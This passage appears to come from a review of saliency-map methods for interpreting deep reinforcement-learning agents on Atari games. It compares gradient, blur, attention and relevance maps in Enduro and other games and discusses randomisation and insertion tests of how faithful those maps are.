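The parallel is limited because Q-learning gives each Q-value a numerical target, so adding the same term to all the Q-values would increase the error. In a dueling network, the argument therefore applies only to the raw advantages, not to the Q-values or the value output. In an actor-critic agent whose actor ends in a softmax, it applies unchanged to any map of the actor's logits.

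Logit gradients usually look sensible, which is puzzling if they are so loosely constrained. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that a classifier's logits also form an implicit model of what images with each label look like, and that the gradients are orderly when this model resembles the real images. They tested this by training 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels. One training penalty improved the implicit model and another made it worse. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least for the network with the improved model, more for the standard network, and most for the network with the worsened model. The standard network still classified more accurately than the network with the improved model, at 78.0% against 72.2%.

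That explanation treats logits as logarithms of probabilities, so it doesn't apply to Q-values. But it does weaken an obvious defence of the Enduro maps, which is that a meaningless term would look like noise. The shared part of the raw advantages is a mixture of learned features, so if those features respond to cars and road edges, its gradient will highlight them too.

Srinivas and Fleuret give a second construction that also applies to quantities without a free term. Adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to an output changes it by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 10. A trained network is unlikely to contain such a regular ripple, but two networks with almost the same outputs can still have very different gradients, and an average slope near zero doesn't guarantee a small slope at a given frame.

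### Comparing the brightness of two maps

The size of a derivative means little without a comparison. If the game awarded ten points for each car instead of one, and nobody rescaled the rewards, the best way to play would stay the same, but the correct Q-values, values and advantages would all be ten times larger, and so would their derivatives.

Comparing the two streams is also difficult. In Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, some 375 times the average action gap of 0.04. These figures are outputs from an agent in another game, and a large output can have a small slope. But if the value changes by even a tenth as the screen changes, that is a change of 1.5, far larger than the gap between the two best actions. Suppose that lighting up one pixel changes the value by 1.5 and the centred advantage by 0.04. On a shared scale where a slope of 1.5 receives the maximum red intensity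 of 255, the advantage map would reach about 7 and look black, even with a car ahead, although a change of 0.04 can be enough to decide the move.

Scaling each map separately hides differences in magnitude between maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) rescaled each map to a range from −1 to 1 before taking absolute values, and acknowledged that this may hide peculiarities of some methods.

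Giving each stream its own scale, fixed across frames, would suit the Enduro claim best. A viewer could then compare the advantage map on an open road with the advantage map behind a car, but could not tell from the maps whether one stream responds more strongly than the other.

### Real local dependence

Within these limits, a gradient accurately measures how sensitive an output is to small changes in each pixel. Adebayo and colleagues found that gradient maps change when the network's weights are randomised, as they should. If the horizon and the score are bright on the value map, the average of the nine Q-values was sensitive to those pixels in that frame.

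Gradients can recover known sensitivities. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applied gradient saliency to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle one of two lobes and switch between them at irregular intervals. Saliency was weak on the lobes and peaked in the region between them, where a small push determines which lobe comes next. Saliency maps for Enduro cannot be checked this way, because nobody knows in advance how strongly a good player's expected score should depend on a pixel at the horizon.

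The same study recommends keeping the gradient's sign and using it to design experiments. If a weather model's gradient highlights a low-pressure system, a researcher can deepen that system in the input and see whether the predicted winds strengthen as physics requires. For the value stream in Enduro, the signed gradient would predict whether brightening a patch of horizon raises or lowers the output, and by roughly how much. Running the network once more on the changed image would test the prediction.

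## Reading maps by eye in Enduro and other games

Most published conclusions about what Atari agents attend to come from people who watched saliency maps alongside the game and described what they saw. Wang and colleagues did this with gradient maps. Later researchers used other kinds of map to study Enduro, and what they saw depends partly on how those maps work.

### Blurring the screen

For each position on the screen, Greydanus and colleagues mix the current frame I with a blurred copy of itself:

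I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × blur(I)

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The mask M is a bell-shaped spot centred on the chosen position, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the frame becomes blurry there and stays sharp elsewhere. The blur has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, which smears the ball in Pong and makes its position less certain. They then run the network on both frames and compute two scores:

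actor saliency = ½ Σ (zₐ − zₐ′)²

critic saliency = ½ (V − V′)²

Here zₐ is the actor's logit for action a, V is the critic's value, and the dashes mark the outputs for the blurred frame. Suppose blurring a car changes the logits for left, straight and right from 2, 0 and 1 to 1, 1 and 1, and the value from 6 to 7. The actor saliency at that position is ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1, and the critic saliency is ½. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction, giving 256 positions on their 80 by 80 frames. They enlarge the two grids to the size of the screen and usually show the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red.

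The change in output approximates a slope in a single direction, from sharp to blurred. Greydanus and colleagues hypothesize that this restriction makes their maps easier to interpret than gradient maps, and they print the two side by side. The blur maps look tidier, but they aren't necessarily more faithful to the network.

Blurring also can't reveal whether an Enduro agent is monitoring a plain, empty patch of road. The patch looks the same after blurring, so its saliency is zero even if the agent would swerve as soon as a car appeared there. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, by Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), notes more generally that such methods can't reveal decisions based on something absent from the frame. For almost any agent that reacts to cars, a blur map would therefore be dark just ahead of the player on a clear road and brighten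 when a car arrives. Wang and colleagues reported this pattern for the advantage stream.

The actor's map also has the same ambiguity as gradient maps of logits. If blurring raised all nine logits by 1, the actor saliency would be ½ × 9 = 4.5, even though the policy would not change. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities. Mott and colleagues used probabilities when they applied the method to their own agents, which avoids the problem.

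### Mountains, cars and flags

The Enduro agent that Greydanus and colleagues trained never surpassed the human baseline. In the frame they published, the actor's map is bright on the distant mountains, though the agent should have been tracking a blue rival car. They presume that the agent used the mountains as "a navigation anchor" and conclude that it was stuck on a distraction. They left out the critic's map, so readers can't tell from the frame whether the actor and critic depended on different parts of the screen.

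In *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019) studied a much stronger agent, RS-Rainbow, which scored 2,329. It is a dueling network with an extra module between the shared filters and the two streams. The module produces two sets of weights for the 7 by 7 grid of features, and the network multiplies the features by these weights before passing them on. For each set, Yang and colleagues found the cell with the highest score, took the gradient of that score with respect to the pixels, and displayed every pixel where the gradient wasn't zero. They called the visible region a "gaze".

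A gaze can cover nearly a fifth of the frame, because with the filter sizes in this network, one cell of the grid can depend on a square of 36 by 36 pixels. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a gaze can't pinpoint individual objects. Some cell also always has the highest score, so the method produces a gaze even when no region matters much.

During normal driving, one gaze stayed on the player's car and the area around it, including the closest rivals. The other moved between near, middle and far stretches of the track and almost always contained cars. Yang and colleagues infer that the agent tracks its own position while watching for collisions. They also describe four departures from this pattern:

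- When 13 cars remained to be passed, the second gaze moved from the road to the counter. Yang and colleagues write that the agent was "celebrating" in advance.
- Once the agent had met the quota, flags replaced the counter and the agent stopped playing until the next day. Both gazes were on the flags.
- Just before the new day began, the agent accelerated while the flags were still up. One gaze was on the mountains and sky, whose colours mark the dawn.
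- In fog, the second gaze drifted to empty fields beside the track, and the agent occasionally hit other cars.

The first two observations suggest that the counter could help a network predict future reward when few cars are left to pass. Once the agent meets the quota, overtaking earns no further reward until the next day. With three cars left, the agent can earn at most three more points that day, while with 150 left the limit is too far away to matter much. This could also explain why the score was bright in Wang and colleagues' value map, although nobody has shown that their network used it this way.

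Yang and colleagues' reading of the fog is less convincing. They attribute the collisions to the agent's difficulty in locating cars, and cite its wandering gaze as evidence. But fog hides distant cars from any player, which is enough to explain some crashes, and the agent's gaze has to fall somewhere even when no cars are visible.

Greydanus and colleagues treat the mountains as a distraction for an agent that plays badly, while Yang and colleagues treat them as a useful clock for an agent that plays well. Both readings may be right, since they concern different moments of play. In each case, though, the researchers already knew how well the agent was playing, and they could not have learned from the map alone whether the mountains were helping it.

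Mott and colleagues also built attention into an agent, an actor-critic with four attention heads. Each head computes weights that add up to one over a 27 by 20 grid covering the screen, and passes on only the weighted sum of the features in the grid. In ten frames of Enduro, the first head put its weight along the horizon and then followed cars that appeared there. The second stayed on the space in front of the player's car, which Mott and colleagues call a "trip-wire", and another mostly followed the player's car and the score.

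They also calculated how much each weight depended on the content of a place and how much on its position. The trip-wire head depended mostly on position, so it can give the road ahead a high weight even when the road is empty. An agent could therefore check the same patch of road all the time and still have a faint advantage map when the road is clear. The weights have limits too. The features in the grid come from convolutional and recurrent layers, so one cell can contain information from neighbouring parts of the screen and from earlier frames.

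### Comparing the Enduro agents

| | What the map shows | Bright regions in Enduro | Enduro score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gradient of each stream's output | Value: road, horizon, score. Advantage: cars immediately ahead | 2,258 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | Effect of blurring on the actor | Distant mountains | Below human |
| Yang and colleagues | Pixels that can affect the highest-scoring cell | Cars near and far, own car, counter, flags, dawn sky | 2,329 |
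| Mott and colleagues | Attention weights | Horizon and cars, space ahead, own car, score | 275% of human |

The distant road, the area near the player and the instrument panel stand out in the maps of all three strong agents. This makes it less likely that Wang and colleagues' maps were a fluke of one network. But any competent player would probably depend on these parts of the screen, because they matter most for the reward. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports something similar for people playing Enduro. Its gaze model predicts that they look mainly at the distant road and sometimes at incoming cars, while its maps of the features behind their decisions highlight cars, road boundaries and the player's own car.

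The recurring pattern doesn't confirm that the value stream responds to the horizon and the advantage stream to nearby cars. In RS-Rainbow, the module that produces the gazes comes before the network splits, so each gaze affects both streams. In Mott and colleagues' agent, all the heads feed one recurrent layer, which produces both the policy and the value. Neither paper reports separate policy and value maps for Enduro.

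In a closer parallel, Mott and colleagues applied the blurring method to their attention agent and an ordinary network, both playing Ms. Pac-Man. Both agents' policy maps were concentrated around Ms. Pac-Man. The attention agent's value map reached further along the paths she might take, while the ordinary network's was mostly on the score. The policy maps agree with Wang and colleagues' idea that choosing an action depends on what is close by. But the value maps differed a good deal between the two agents, so value maps do not always highlight what is far ahead.

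Architecture affects the maps even when the training method stays the same. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) trained agents with several attention designs using one actor-critic algorithm, and drew their maps for the same frames of human play. They measured how high each map was where the players had looked, in standard deviations above the map's average. In Enduro, their main design scored 1.59, a version of Yang and colleagues' module 0.92 and an older design 0.59, averaged over five agents each. On another measure of agreement with human gaze, which corrects for the places where people usually look, the version of Yang and colleagues' module did slightly better than the main design.

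The agents in the table differ in more than architecture. Greydanus and colleagues' agent was the weak player, and their Enduro map is the only one made by blurring, so its bright mountains could reflect the agent's lack of skill, the method or the choice of frame. Preprocessing also differs. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, note that their preprocessing removes the displayed score in most games. Separating these influences would require making every kind of map for the same agents and frames. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as making maps for a single agent in a few situations and inspecting them by eye.

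### The kill shot in Pong

In Pong, saliency maps changed how Greydanus and colleagues explained their agent's success. The agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching the games, the researchers first thought that the agent lured the opponent towards the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But in the maps, almost nothing was salient as the ball approached except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent, and that it would not play robustly against others.

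Weitkamp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late convolutional layer by their influence on the chosen action. Their fully trained agent won every round after the first with the same shot and mostly didn't appear to react to the ball. The map of an agent with much less training followed the ball, and that agent scored about 15 on average, against 21 for the fully trained one. The agreement between the two methods supports the conclusion, but the repeated shot is visible without a map, and the fully trained agent's score didn't vary over 100 games.

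Another possible explanation for the dark ball is that the agent remembers its path. Greydanus and colleagues' agents receive one frame at a time and carry information forward in a recurrent memory, but the method blurs only the current frame. An agent that has already worked out where the ball is going may lose little when the latest image of it is blurred. When they shrank the memory's contents by 1% at each step, the policy in Pong was most sensitive to the change immediately before the ball reached the paddle. They regard this result as preliminary, and it fits an agent that remembers the ball's path and one that repeats memorised moves equally well.

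After the kill shot, saliency centred entirely on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues say this makes sense because the paddles' positions can no longer affect the outcome. Wang and colleagues used much the same fact, that the choice of action hardly matters, to explain why a map was faint. The two explanations are compatible if the bright ball belongs to the critic's map, since a point is about to be scored. But Greydanus and colleagues don't say which map they mean, so the actor's map may also have been bright when no action could make a difference.

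### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks without coming back down. Greydanus and colleagues expected a promising place for a tunnel to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map showed fairly little saliency, and 20 frames later the far left of the wall was bright and remained bright for the next 70 frames. They describe this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

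Nikulin and colleagues saw two attention patterns in their Breakout agents and explained them differently. In one design, attention moved to the end of the tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, which they took to mean that the agent regards shooting through it as a good strategy. In the other, attention moved to the upper part of the screen after several bricks were gone and stayed there when the ball moved elsewhere. They speculate that this agent has no concept of a tunnel and simply aims where it has already hit. Both patterns would fit either explanation. An agent that aims at old gaps would also produce a tunnel, and its attention could also settle on the end of it.

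In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) grouped 120,000 game states by the activity in the last hidden layer of a deep Q-network and found groups that the agent left only once the tunnel was finished. The predicted value rose as fewer bricks remained in the tunnel and peaked when it opened. This shows that the network distinguishes stages of digging and predicts more reward as the agent progresses through them, which a bright patch on the wall can't show by itself. These results don't settle whether the agent aims for the tunnel or makes one by repeatedly hitting the ball the same way.

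### Score pixels

Zahavy and colleagues also made gradient maps of the value predictions of deep Q-networks, and found that in several games the predictions depended on the pixels of the displayed score. They suspected this could do harm. In Breakout, a player who clears the wall gets a second, identical one, and only the score distinguishes the two. Each wall is worth 448 points, and the best agents of the time reached about 450. A network whose predictions depended on the scores from the first wall might fail to treat the second as the same task.

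The score of 450 is consistent with this idea, but also with others. Zahavy and colleagues describe the agent getting stuck when few bricks are left, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern that hits none of them. They proposed training an agent without the score pixels but didn't report doing so.

Their networks had a single stream, as did the ordinary network in which Mott and colleagues found that the value map mostly highlighted the score. Sensitivity to the score is therefore not unique to dueling networks.

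### A survey of 46 claims

Atrey and colleagues checked how often researchers had tested such readings. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers, out of a pool of 90, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 claims treated salient regions as what the agent was focusing on.

| Kind of map | Claims | Offered an explanation | Tested by experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
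| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

One of the three tests was to watch the agent play more games, and the other two changed the game image. The untested claims based on gradient maps include the caption about Enduro in the dueling network paper. Greydanus and colleagues had checked their method on agents trained with planted hints, but that check didn't test their interpretations of the Pong or Breakout maps.

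The total makes the survey look broader than it was, because 17 of the 21 gradient claims come from Yang and colleagues' paper, and many of those describe single pictures. Nine of the 46 claims are about Enduro. Seven of them come from Yang and colleagues, one from Wang and colleagues, and one from Mott and colleagues. None of the nine was tested, so the result for Enduro doesn't depend on how the claims are counted.

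Atrey and colleagues call many of these readings subjective. Saliency methods don't define "aiming" or "tunnelling", so each viewer has to decide which patterns count, and viewers may disagree. Atrey and colleagues add that people make sense of games by sorting shapes into objects and looking for causes, so they are likely to see objects and causes in a map whether or not the network represents them.

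Atrey and colleagues also object that some claims could never be proved wrong. Their example comes from Seaquest, where the player shoots enemies and rescues divers. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a salient diver was "misunderstood as an enemy" because the agent shot at it. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could count against that claim. The objection seems slightly too strong, because the claim could be tested. If the agent treats divers as enemies, replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should have little effect on its choice of action. Zahavy and colleagues offered no such prediction, so the problem is how they stated the claim.

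Atrey and colleagues call saliency maps exploratory, meaning that a map can suggest what to test, and they don't recommend abandoning them. In Greydanus and colleagues' work on Ms. Pac-Man, for example, several partly trained agents appeared to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts. The researchers then checked the rewards and found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so it had no direct penalty to learn from. Anyone can verify that reward without relying on the saliency maps.

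To make such hypotheses testable, Atrey and colleagues suggest stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should follow. In Enduro, cars immediately ahead are salient in the advantage map, the advantage stream has supposedly learned to recognise an imminent collision, and the agent should steer around the cars. If this claim is right, the agent will also avoid a car placed where it rarely met one in training. The word "only" in the caption also implies that changing the horizon or the counter on a clear road will leave the advantages almost unchanged.

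## Computational tests of whether maps match the network

Anyone with access to a network can test a saliency map without interpreting it. One test is to scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes. Another is to cover the whole screen, uncover the pixels in the order the map ranks them, and record how quickly the network's output rises. Both are tests of fidelity, which is how well the map matches what the output depends on.

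### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the new map with the original after each layer. In a second test they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

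Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed the first test. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained network. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) suggests using guided backpropagation to locate an error in one layer or stream of an agent's network. This result casts doubt on that suggestion, because a map that doesn't change when a layer is scrambled can't show that the layer is faulty.

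Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, a bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. A viewer judging by eye could have mistaken the map of a largely random network for that of a trained one. When the signs were included, however, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. The Enduro maps leave out the sign, but they use plain gradients, which did better in these tests.

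Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the outcome depends on the images and the task. A picture from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. A random network may respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should, so similar maps are weak evidence about the method that produced them. They therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this test, highlighting the espresso in the trained network and both photographs in the random one.

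An Enduro frame has the same problem as the digits. Most of it is flat colour, and the sharp edges belong to cars, the roadside, the horizon and the counter, which a good player also needs to see. A random network might highlight several of them. Drawing the value and advantage maps of an untrained dueling network for the same frame would test this, but Wang and colleagues didn't publish such maps.

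Passing the test is necessary, but it doesn't show that an interpretation is right. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests and still be useless for the task at hand. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure because earlier work had found that it can stay deceptively high after randomization. For the Enduro maps, a pass would rule out that they merely trace edges, but it wouldn't show whether the bright horizon has anything to do with future cars.

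### Three ways to score a covered patch

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) made what they believed was the first computational comparison of saliency methods for game-playing agents. They trained single-stream deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, but scored the maps separately for state value and for advantage, so the results are directly relevant to the Enduro claim.

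They compared five perturbation methods. Occlusion slides a patch across the screen, as in Zeiler and Fergus, and is scored here by how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls. The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues sums the squared changes over all actions. RISE covers many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results. LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels and fits a simple model to the effect of deleting them. SARFA is designed to isolate what matters for the chosen action.

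SARFA first uses the softmax function to turn the Q-values for a screen I into a probability P(I,a) for each action a. If I′ is the screen with a patch covered and a\* is the chosen action, the drop in that action's probability is

Δp = P(I,a\*) − P(I′,a\*).

A drop could also come from a general upheaval among the other actions. SARFA therefore takes the probabilities of the other actions, rescales them to add up to one, and measures how much they changed with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The last steps are

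K = 1 / (1 + KL)

saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

The result is the harmonic mean of K and Δp. It is high only if covering the patch makes the chosen action much less probable without changing the relative probabilities of the other actions. The journal version of the benchmark (2022) uses this formula. The preprint gives K as the divergence itself, which would raise the score when those relative probabilities change, the effect SARFA is meant to discount.

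An invented example shows how far the formulas can differ. Covering the counter lowers all three Q-values by 1, while covering a car lowers only the Q-value for the chosen action, left.

| | Q left | Q straight | Q right | Occlusion | Blur formula | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 2 | 0 | 1 | | | |
| Counter covered | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Car covered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.39 |

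Occlusion doesn't distinguish the counter from the car. The blur formula scores the counter three times as high as the car because it counts a change in the state's value once for every action. SARFA scores the counter zero because the agent's preferences are the same with or without it.

Huber and colleagues also ran the randomization test on 1,000 states from each game. Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best gradient methods do in image classifiers. One exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer was random, although that layer has the most direct effect on the decision. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output weights. Huber and colleagues think the original formula picks up a general disturbance across the outputs,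 which random output weights would presumably transmit too. Their agents output Q-values, whereas Greydanus and colleagues applied the formula to an actor's logits, so the result may not fully apply there. It doesn't apply to the critic's map, because the critic has only one output.

### The insertion test

The insertion test asks whether the pixels that a map ranks highest really have the most influence on the output. For each state, Huber and colleagues proceeded as follows:

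1. They recorded the action that the agent chose on the complete screen.
2. They covered the whole screen, either in black or with random noise.
3. They uncovered the 84 pixels that the map ranked highest, about 1.2% of the screen.
4. They ran the network on the partly covered screen and noted its output for the original action.
5. They repeated the last two steps, moving down the ranking, until the whole screen was visible.
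6. They plotted the output at each step and took the area under the curve.

A good map should make the output rise early, which gives a large area under the curve. For the state value, Huber and colleagues plotted the Q-value of the chosen action, divided by its value on the complete screen. For the advantage, they subtracted the mean Q-value from the chosen action's Q-value. This difference is the centred advantage, so it avoids the undetermined term in the raw advantage stream. The state-value measure isolates its stream less well, because a Q-value also includes the advantage.

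The table shows the average results with black covering. The last two columns come from maps filled with random numbers.

| | Occlusion: Q-value | Occlusion: advantage | SARFA: Q-value | SARFA: advantage | Random map: Q-value | Random map: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
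| Breakout | 3.16 | 0.02 | 1.97 | 0.53 | 2.13 | 0.07 |

In all four games, occlusion does better than SARFA on the Q-value but worse on the advantage. In Breakout, occlusion ranks pixels well for the Q-value but does worse than a random map for the advantage. Versions of LIME outperform both methods on the two measures in Breakout and on the Q-value in Space Invaders. Because the order of occlusion and SARFA depends on the measure, it is hard to call a map faithful without saying which quantity it is supposed to explain.

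Huber and colleagues found that none of the SARFA maps they inspected for Ms. Pac-Man marked the displayed score, while maps from all the other methods frequently did. They explain that the score is a good indicator of the state's value, but that a player doesn't need it to choose the next move. SARFA ignores any change that shifts all the Q-values equally, which suggests that covering the score had roughly that effect. Wang and colleagues reported a similar result for Enduro, where the value map was bright on the score. The Ms. Pac-Man result independently supports a split between value and choice, although it comes from a different game, a single-stream network and maps that people inspected by eye.

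In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion averaged 3.08 with a standard deviation of 3.2 across states, and SARFA averaged 0.83 with a standard deviation of 1.8. With 1,000 states, the difference between the averages is probably real, even though successive states resemble one another, but it may not hold in a given frame. Huber and colleagues had also tuned every method for the insertion test, trying 4,918 combinations of settings on ten Ms. Pac-Man states. The figures therefore show how each method performs after this tuning, not with the settings people usually choose.

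Scores above 1 are odd. If the area is the average height of the curve, as the size of the figures suggests, occlusion's 3.08 means that partly covered screens had on average about three times the Q-value of the complete screen. This is partly because the scores are divided by the complete screen's Q-value. The agent's Q-values ranged from about 1 to about 50, and dividing by a small one can produce a very large ratio. The high scores also show that the network gives strange outputs for screens that would never appear in a game. The test gives a map a high score for raising the output quickly, even when the output goes far past the value the map was meant to explain.

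### The covering changes the ranking

The methods did well when the test covered the screen in much the same way as they did themselves. Huber and colleagues drew further maps with grey patches for occlusion and with blurring for SARFA. The results for Ms. Pac-Man were:

| | Q-value, black test | Q-value, noise test | Advantage, black test | Advantage, noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
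| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black patches is the best method in the first column and worse than a random map in the second. With grey patches, the reverse is true. Blurring, which is meant to avoid the choice of a colour, was just as specialised. Huber and colleagues conclude that a perturbation map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of perturbation, and that users have to decide which kinds are meaningful for their purpose.

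The reversal between value and advantage partly holds under the noise test. In Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, grey occlusion still does better on the Q-value and blurred SARFA on the advantage, though SARFA's lead in Frostbite is only 0.73 to 0.66. On the advantage in Space Invaders, the two are almost equal, at 1.04 for occlusion and 1.02 for SARFA, and in Breakout occlusion does better. The claim that different methods suit value and advantage is therefore well supported for black covering, but less so in general.

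Work on image models has the same difficulty. *MambaLIFT* (2026) tests its maps by replacing pixels with the mean colour, then repeats the test with blurred pixels because the results depend on the replacement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a standard insertion test that starts from a blurred image and a matching deletion test that sets pixels to zero. In Enduro, replacing pixels with black would change little on a dark road but would add a large dark shape to a bright landscape, so the time of day could affect the result.

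### Relevance propagation in a dueling network

Huber, Schiller and André (2019), in *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, worked with dueling networks and returned to Enduro itself. Relevance propagation needs a rule for dividing the Q-value between the two streams before it can go further back. They kept only the positive contributions:

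V⁺ = max(0, V(s))

A⁺ = max(0, A(s,a) − mean A(s,a′))

and gave the streams the shares

value: Q(s,a) × V⁺ / (V⁺ + A⁺)

advantage: Q(s,a) × A⁺ / (V⁺ + A⁺).

When the invented driver has a car close ahead, the Q-value of 9 for "left" divides into 6 for the value stream and 3 for the advantage stream. On the open road, the best action's Q-value of 10.2 divides into 10 and 0.2. A relevance map of the advantage stream, drawn on a fixed scale, must therefore be faint when the choice of action hardly matters. A gradient map need not be, so Wang and colleagues' explanation for their faint map fits the later relevance method better than their own gradient method.

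The total relevance is well defined, but its distribution over the screen is less so. Relevance passes back from the advantage output through the weights that produce the raw output for the chosen action, so the undetermined part of that output, which all actions share, can change which pixels receive relevance.

Huber, Schiller and André compared two rules for passing relevance through the layers below. The first divides each unit's relevance among the units that contributed positively to it. The second, which they proposed to make maps easier for people to read, passes all of a unit's relevance to its largest contributor in the later convolutional layers. They applied both rules to the advantage in an Enduro frame with cars ahead, and marked the area that Wang and colleagues' gradient map had highlighted in similar situations. The first rule highlighted the cars and the edges of the road,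 while the second highlighted only the cars inside the marked area.

The agreement is encouraging because the second network was trained separately and the method is different. But a rule that keeps only the largest contributor will always give a tidier picture, so we can't infer from the tidiness whether the advantage stream uses the road edges. If the first rule is right, the stream uses them even when a car is ahead, a case where the caption in the dueling paper mentions only the car. Huber, Schiller and André call the course of the road "not particularly important in this situation", which is a judgement about driving, not about the network. They ran neither an insertion test nor a randomization test on these maps. They also cut the displayed score out of the printed frame, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage stream used it.

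### Newer tests on agents

Researchers now commonly measure an explanation's fidelity to an agent by removing the features it marks as critical and seeing how much worse the agent performs, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This test works badly for value maps because a trained dueling network chooses its actions from the advantage stream alone. Removing the pixels that a value map highlights therefore shows only how much the advantage stream depended on them, and an accurate value map could score worse than an inaccurate one.

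*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* tests how well a player's next action can be predicted from Atari frames, first complete and then masked to show only the highlighted parts. Masking reduced accuracy about twice as much, in relative terms, for agents as for people. According to the paper, this suggests that agents' attention is more spread out. If so, a compact bright patch may leave out much of what an agent's choice depends on. However, the masks came from a model trained to predict actions, not from the agent's gradients.

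*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applies gradient methods to neural networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the single location that the gradient ranked highest altered the network's next decision in 47% to 52% of steps. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third method were almost equally faithful by this measure, within 0.02 of one another, but they disagreed about which kind of information mattered most. The study also repeated the test on networks with random weights. In one design, the trained network changed its decision only about 1.7 times as often as the random one, compared with roughly 3.5 times or more in others, so part of that design's saliency came from its architecture rather than learning.

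All these tests are substitutes for knowing the right answer. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that nobody has an independent account of how a trained agent works to check a map against. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program through which gradients can flow, and matched the original emulator pixel for pixel in all 64 supported games. Since every step of the console is known, researchers can check whether a saliency method finds the part of the machine that produced a given pixel. This could expose bad methods, but the gradients come from a softened version of the console's logic, and the test doesn't explain how the agent's network works.

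### Testing two maps of one frame

Wang and colleagues used the same gradient method for both streams, but the benchmark results show that a method can rank pixels well for one quantity and badly for the other. If plain gradients suit the value stream better, the two Enduro maps could differ even where the streams depend on the same pixels. Huber, Limmer and André tested only perturbation methods, so their results don't show whether plain gradients have this problem.

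A dueling network would make the test easy because it outputs the value directly. One could uncover a frame in the order given by each map in turn, recording both the value and the centred advantage. If Wang and colleagues are right, each map should restore its own stream's output faster than the other map does. If either map restored both quantities equally well, the maps would not be evidence that the streams use different parts of the screen. An empty road under the same light would be a sensible background for the covered parts, with black and noise as checks.

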